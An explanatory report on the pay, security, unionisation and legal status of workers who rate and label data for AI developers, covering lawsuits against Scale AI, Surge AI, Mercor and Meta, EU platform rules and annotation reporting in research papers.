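An AI model can weaken workers' bargaining position even if it can't do their jobs as well as they can. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, told the interviewers that her team had felt safe because its AI tool could not check all 400 of the client's style guidelines. The client then began cutting the guidelines to around 200. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review makes the related point that when employers overpromise cheap AI replacements, workers who believe them may accept less, even if the replacements would not have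 worked.

Demand for people to train and test AI has kept growing, though, and some of the new work needs scarce expertise. A specialist who can earn $300 an hour can more easily refuse a bad project than a generalist earning $16. But specialists often have another profession, can bargain for themselves and spend only a few hours a week on this work, so they have less reason to join a union. The workers who most want a union may therefore be the first to lose their jobs to automation.

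### What workers have asked for and won

The demands fall into four groups, and workers have won much more on pay and security than on the other two.

| | What workers ask for | What they have won |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Common pay bands, living wages, pay for waiting and training | Appen's raises in 2023 |
| Security | Longer contracts, direct employment, notice, better redundancy terms | Notice and severance for Google Help; six raters reinstated at Appen |
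| Health | Counselling, insurance, paid recovery time, limits on distressing work | Guaranteed remote work for Google Help, which helps people with disabilities |
| Control over the work | Clear metrics, fair appeals, realistic times, freedom to refuse tasks | A ban on keystroke and mouse monitoring for Google Help |

GlobalLogic's raters focused on pay and security in their Alphabet Workers Union letter and did not ask for more time per task or better guidelines. Pay and security were probably more urgent for raters who couldn't afford a day off. They wanted representatives of both groups of raters to help draw up pay bands, and they wanted back pay for holidays since Thanksgiving 2024. In their own survey, 70% of those who had been promoted had received no raise, and 85% of respondents had no sick leave.

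They also argued that poor conditions hurt the product. Using 50 departures in a month as an example, they calculated that replacing those workers would cost at least $540,000, assuming that each replacement costs 30% of a $36,000 salary. They added from experience that raters were turning down jobs as editors and reviewers because these brought more responsibility but no more money, which should worry a vendor that relies on reviewers to catch mistakes.

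In the American survey, 63% of respondents wanted paid time to recover from upsetting work, 35% wanted the right to opt out of it, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor who dealt with violent and abusive material, refused to sign hers, and the company apparently did not pursue the matter. Kirk suggested limiting such jobs to between six months and a year, then transferring workers at the same pay.

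The demands about control are the most directly connected to data quality. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and union member, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because an hour of independent research took too long. If the model being rated also supplies the facts, a rater may mark its mistakes as correct. A right to spend longer on unfamiliar items, or to skip them, would help prevent this.

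The demand for a right to refuse work has so far come from people in a stronger position than most raters. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that 1,200 research and other staff at Google DeepMind's London office were about to vote on a union at the start of December 2026. The organisers want the right to refuse military and surveillance projects on ethical grounds. Unlike most raters, these employees work directly for Google and would be expensive to replace.

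### Whether a contract has changed the ratings

No known agreement has changed allotted times, rules on skipping or rating guidelines. The ban on keystroke monitoring comes closest because it changes how a vendor can check work, but it does not give workers a say in what they check or how fast. In her 2025 interview, after the Google Help contract took effect, Kirk said writers were spending a quarter of their day on complaints about errors, many of which they traced to the AI tools. The contract had not settled who decides when to use those tools.

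A union contract with a vendor doesn't bind the vendor's client. Accenture can promise not to install monitoring software, but it can't rewrite Google's guidelines. If a client sets the time for a task and pays the vendor accordingly, a vendor that promises its raters twice as long must either lose money or persuade the client to pay more. A contract could still oblige the vendor to record every task that raters find too short and show the figures to the client. This would cost little and might persuade the client to pay for more time.

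Nor does anyone appear to have published a measurement of data quality before and after workers won something. The Appen raise of January 2023 was a good opportunity, since thousands of raters got up to 40% more at about the same time. Google or Appen could have compared the raters' accuracy on check items before and after the raise with that of raters at another vendor who got nothing:

effect of the raise = (Appen after − Appen before) − (other vendor after − other vendor before)

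If accuracy rose from 84% to 87% at Appen and from 85% to 86% at the other vendor, subtracting the second change from the first would remove the effect of anything that changed at both, such as easier check items, and leave a gain of two points. The comparison would be misleading if something else changed at only one vendor. Repeating it with only the raters who worked in both periods would help show whether raters became more careful or the raise attracted and kept better ones. The companies would need only the records that vendors already keep to score their workers.

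## Who is legally responsible, and what buyers disclose

A union contract with a vendor binds the vendor's client only if the law treats the client as an employer too, and many platform workers have no legal employer. Most legal disputes over data work therefore concern whether the worker is an employee and whether the AI developer is a joint employer, meaning that it shares legal responsibility for a vendor's workers because it controls their working conditions. The table shows the legal consequences of each answer in the United States.

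| | If the worker is an employee | If the developer is also a joint employer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Minimum wage and overtime rules apply | The worker can claim unpaid wages from the developer as well as the vendor |
| Safety | The employer has duties under workplace safety law | The developer can share those duties |
| Bargaining | Federal law protects organising and bargaining | The developer must bargain over the conditions it controls |

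Independent contractors have none of these rights by default. They may even break antitrust law if they agree on a minimum price, as a union would.

### Contractor or employee

American federal law classifies workers by whether they are in business for themselves or depend economically on the company. On 19 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a new rule for deciding this, effective 22 January 2027. The two most important factors are how much the company controls the work and whether the worker can make a profit or loss through her own initiative or investment. What happens in practice counts for more than what the contract allows.

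Raters on platforms such as Outlier can choose their hours, which points towards contractor status. Scale AI, Outlier's owner, told Silva that its contributors "choose when and how much they work". But the platform sets the price, the allotted time and the guidelines, and raters can earn more only by working longer or faster. A lawyer with her own practice who negotiates a fee for occasional AI work looks much more like a business. Two people on the same platform could therefore have different legal statuses.

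The federal rule does not override state law, and California's is much stricter. Under its ABC test, a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it does not control how she works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent business of the same kind. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* argues that a company selling labelled data will struggle to show that labelling is outside its usual business. The law firm is looking for clients with such claims, but its argument is hard to fault. A hospital that hired a freelancer to label scans would have a better chance of showing that the work is outside its usual business.

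State law also affects how much raters can claim for unpaid time. Suppose a rater in California earns $30 an hour for 20 hours of tasks and spends another five hours on unpaid training, which brings her average to $24 an hour. Federal courts generally compare a week's total pay with its total hours, so she has no federal minimum-wage claim even if she is an employee. California does not allow this averaging. If the training counts as work, the company owes her at least the state minimum of $16.90 for each of the five hours, or $84.50.

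### The suits against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI contributor, challenged the company's use of contractors in a California class action in December 2024. According to King & Siegel, the complaint alleged that Scale AI took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. After mediation, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying liability, and the court preliminarily approved the deal. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale AI as contributors, directly or through two related firms, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026.

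King & Siegel estimate that the case involved thousands of workers. If there were 10,000, the fund would come to $1,250 each before legal fees. The case settled without a court ruling on whether the contributors were employees. Other platforms now know that such a claim can be expensive, but the settlement does not bind other judges.

A second wage case shows that a worker's employment status may have little to do with the work she does. Chloe Agape joined Scale AI as a contractor in November 2023, became an hourly employee the following March and a salaried one in June. She says she did similar work throughout, according to Gazetteer SF. She sued on 9 May 2025, the same day the federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company, which left enforcement largely to private lawsuits.

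In a separate case about safety, six people sued in January 2025 over what they called severe psychological harm from disturbing content on Outlier, as *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure* reports. Workplace safety law mainly protects employees, so contractors may have to rely on general negligence law, which usually requires proving that the company was careless and that this caused the harm. That is difficult when the harm is psychological and has several possible causes.

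Surge AI faces claims like McKinney's. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that a worker sued the company in California on 20 May 2025 for allegedly denying annotators the minimum wage, overtime and breaks. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the worker, adds claims for unpaid training and business expenses in *AI Taskers and Trainers*. The firm says the workers had little or no control over their projects, pay, clients or deadlines, and it reports no outcome in the case.

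The workers' suit against Mercor, filed in federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026, is potentially larger. It alleges that the company wrongly treated more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). A month after the filing, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

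Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker, and American companies can generally require workers to arbitrate their claims one at a time. If Mercor owed each of 30,000 people $1,000, a class action would be worth $30 million and would easily attract lawyers, but few lawyers would take a single $1,000 claim. Workers' lawyers have sometimes responded by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, which leaves the company with large fees. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and set no precedent, so later workers learn little from them.

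### Whether Google employs its vendors' raters

American labour law and wage law use different tests for joint employment. In late February 2026, the National Labor Relations Board restored its 2020 rule on who must bargain with a union. Under that rule, a client is a joint employer only if it exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over an essential condition of employment. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) list wages, benefits, hours, hiring, dismissal, discipline, supervision and direction as examples. A broader 2023 rule would also have counted indirect control and control that a client had reserved but never used.

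The NLRB's return to its 2020 joint employer rule changed little in practice. *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action* (James and Blakely, 2026) explains that the 2023 rule had never taken effect because a court struck it down. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule* (2026) also reports no practical effect. A service workers' union is challenging the 2020 rule in a federal appeals court.

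For Google, much depends on what counts as direction. Under the 2020 rule, a client can tell a vendor's staff what to do, where and when without becoming their supervisor, as long as it does not tell them how to do it. Rating guidelines are largely about how to do the work, since they specify what to look up, which faults matter and how to weigh them. Google could reply that it is only describing the product it is buying, as a shop does when it orders shirts of a certain size. It could add that GlobalLogic hires the raters, pays them and decides whom to dismiss.

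The narrow rule does not always protect Google. Six weeks after restoring the rule, the board ruled that Google must join the Google Help talks. But the Google Help team does different work from the raters at GlobalLogic, and a tribunal would have to look separately at how Google controls those raters.

Wage law could become more favourable to clients. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) proposed four questions for deciding whether a company is a joint employer. The answers below are a plausible reading of Google's position, based on public statements by workers and companies.

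| Question | Google and GlobalLogic's raters |
|---|---|
| Does it hire or fire the worker? | No, though it can end the vendor's contract |
| Does it substantially control her schedule or conditions? | Disputed |
| Does it set her rate and method of pay? | No, though the price it pays the vendor limits her wages |
| Does it keep her employment records? | Probably not |

The proposal would also exclude quality-control standards from the assessment. That could matter a great deal for data work, because clients control raters largely through quality standards. A minimum accuracy score would presumably be excluded. A 15-minute limit is harder to classify, because it sets the pace of a rater's day but has no obvious effect on the quality of the answer. Comments on the proposal closed on 22 June 2026, and it would not be binding until the department adopted a final version.

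If a court finds joint employment, each company is liable for the full amount of unpaid minimum wages and overtime, according to Mondaq. A rater whose staffing agency went bankrupt could then collect from the client. *New Guidance From the Federal Government About What Constitutes a Joint Employer* (Kerbaugh, Robins and Kebede, 2026) notes that liability can also extend to safety and labour law.

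Commercial power alone satisfies neither test, even though a client can strongly influence whether workers keep their jobs without directing any of them. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google quickly cut ties with Scale AI. Silva cites reports that Google's business had been worth $150 million, about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue. A month later, Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

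### The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama

Kenyan courts have been more open to holding the client responsible. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator at Sama's Nairobi office, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over pay, working conditions and psychological harm. In 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued over the loss of their jobs, naming both companies and Majorel, the vendor that took over the work. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was a foreign company, and that it did not employ the moderators.

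In June 2023, a judge in the second case found provisionally that Sama was Meta's agent and that Meta was the moderators' main employer, because they did Meta's work on its systems and to its standards. Settlement talks failed that autumn. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could proceed against Meta in Kenya, leaving a trial to decide whether Meta was the moderators' employer and owed them anything.

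The cases concern social media moderation, but the reasoning could apply to a developer whose guidelines and software control a rater's daily work. A victory would help workers less if clients responded by leaving. Silva warns that companies can move data work across borders quickly, which pressures governments to weaken labour protections, and gives Kenya as an example.

### Europe's rules for platforms

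Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, the law presumes that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work. The platform must then prove that she is not. National law still defines direction and control, taking the EU court's decisions into account, so the same facts could lead to different results in Poland and Portugal.

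The directive covers annotation platforms if they provide a service at a distance by electronic means and at a customer's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work can be online. Outlier or Clickworker would be hard to exclude, but a small vendor whose managers assign and check everything by hand could fall outside the definition. The platform's headquarters can be anywhere, but the worker must do the work in the EU, so the directive does not cover an annotator in Nairobi who labels data for a company in Berlin.

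Its rules on automated management also protect people who really are self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for that decision, or for refusing to pay for work, and must answer a request for a review within two weeks. It may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether she will join a union. It must provide a way for workers to contact one another privately. The Outlier worker who waited three months to recover an account, and the Mindrift worker who never learned which rule she had broken, would have had stronger claims under these rules.

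A decision may count as automated under EU law even if a person signs off on it. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) describes a 2023 decision in which the EU's highest court treated an automatically generated credit score as an automated decision, even though bank staff decided on the loan afterwards. The same year, an Amsterdam court found that Uber's human review of drivers' deactivations was merely symbolic. Both cases applied the EU's general data protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects. In 2021 Italy's regulator used that law to fine the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each over how their software scored riders and allocated work.

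The AI Act, another EU law, classes most AI systems that do an employer's job as high-risk and requires that humans be able to oversee them. OnLabor notes that the Act's duties fall mainly on whoever supplies the system. A platform that builds its own scoring software could be both supplier and user.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. If a government is late, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, and the worker may be able to claim damages from the state. Existing national laws differ widely. Spain's 2021 presumption of employment covers delivery riders but not annotators, while Belgium has had a broader presumption for platform workers since 2023.

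The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, has been working on rules that could reach further. At its June 2025 conference, delegates decided to draft a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and left the final text to a second round in June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Kenya or the Philippines could use one to strengthen the position of annotators who work for foreign clients, but a country that competes for this work on price has a reason not to ratify.

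### What buyers promise and publish

Buyers could improve conditions without a court ruling. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and campaign groups, issued guidelines in 2022 for companies that buy "data enrichment", its term for labelling and similar work. The Partnership asks buyers to pay everyone more than the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, check the instructions and give workers a regular way to communicate with the buyer. Google DeepMind helped test the approach and published an account of how it had changed its own projects.

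The guidelines are voluntary, and signing up to them does not trigger inspections. Google has adopted its own guidelines on ethical sourcing, and Amazon told Silva that its supply chain standards apply to all suppliers. Microsoft has gone further by publishing a human rights assessment that identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks in its AI supply chain. Silva concludes that outsiders can hardly judge whether these measures work, because the companies disclose so little about their vendors and how they oversee them.

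The closest thing to an outside audit comes from the research project Fairwork, which had assessed four of the 30 vendors that Silva identified. All four scored below five out of ten. Two guaranteed the local minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected the right to organise. Appen replied that it has since introduced rates equivalent to at least the local minimum wage. Scale AI called parts of the assessment too subjective and said it has safeguards to keep earnings above the minimum. Whether such safeguards work depends on whether a company counts unpaid waiting and training as working time.

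Amazon's cloud marketplace screens labelling firms for cybersecurity and asks whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements, but Silva found no indication that it screens for pay or working conditions. Adding a few questions about the hourly wage, unpaid time and appeals would take Amazon very little extra work, since it already screens these firms.

Developers have sometimes published more. Anthropic did so for its 2022 red-teaming crowd, but not for the workers behind Claude 3. A company may reasonably want to keep its vendors' names from competitors, but it could still publish the range of hourly pay and allotted times.

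### What research papers record

Academic researchers have fewer commercial secrets to protect, yet their papers often leave out the same details. *Who Annotates in NLP?* covers 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025 at the field's main conferences and in one journal. The papers describe 2,667 annotation tasks.

The researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation". They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and fill in a form with 26 categories. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, the model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. The table shows how often papers reported six of the details.

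| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Papers also often omit pay. Human coders agreed well on pay but often disagreed on recruitment, expertise and guidelines, so the figures for those three categories are less certain. Reporting rates across the field may be lower than these figures, since the search favoured papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract. If a paper doesn't mention training, the annotators may still all have been trained.

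Each task also received a score, which was the share of applicable details that were reported. The average score rose between 2018 and 2021. In 2022 the field introduced a checklist of questions about a paper's data and annotators, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and progress slowed afterwards. Papers in which people evaluate a model's output, as chatbot raters do, consistently reported less than papers that create a dataset.

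The gaps make projects very hard to compare. If papers reported training, language proficiency and guidelines independently, only about 41 of the 2,667 tasks would have all three. The real number should be higher, because careful researchers probably report several details together, but it cannot exceed the roughly 499 tasks for which papers mention training.

Better reporting of pay is of limited use if other records are missing. Suppose a developer buys equal numbers of labels from two vendors, one that allows 30 minutes per task and one that allows 15, and publishes the combined labels, which are 82.5% accurate. An outsider who checks every label against the facts still cannot tell whether both vendors were 82.5% accurate or one was 85% accurate and the other 80%. If the data identified the vendor for each label, she could see any gap, and if the developer also published the time limits,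 she could see whether the vendor that allowed more time did better. But the developer may have sent that vendor easier prompts, so she would also need to know how the developer divided the work.

Voluntary disclosure can also skew the public data, because a company that pays $20 an hour has less reason to hide it than one that pays $2. If only the better employers publish their conditions, the data will cover a narrow range of pay and include little about the lowest-paid work, where the effect on quality may be largest.

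*Who Annotates in NLP?* recommends that every paper report details such as recruitment, training, pay and quality control, plus any others relevant to the task. It does not specifically list time limits, unpaid waiting or the right to skip. A useful record for each label would include anonymous codes for the rater and vendor, the version of the guidelines, the time allowed and taken, how the vendor paid, and whether the rater could skip the task. Most vendors already log nearly all of this to manage their workers. If the codes were easy to trace, publishing the records could identify individual raters to their employer, so a developer might have to limit the full records to outside researchers who agree to protect them.
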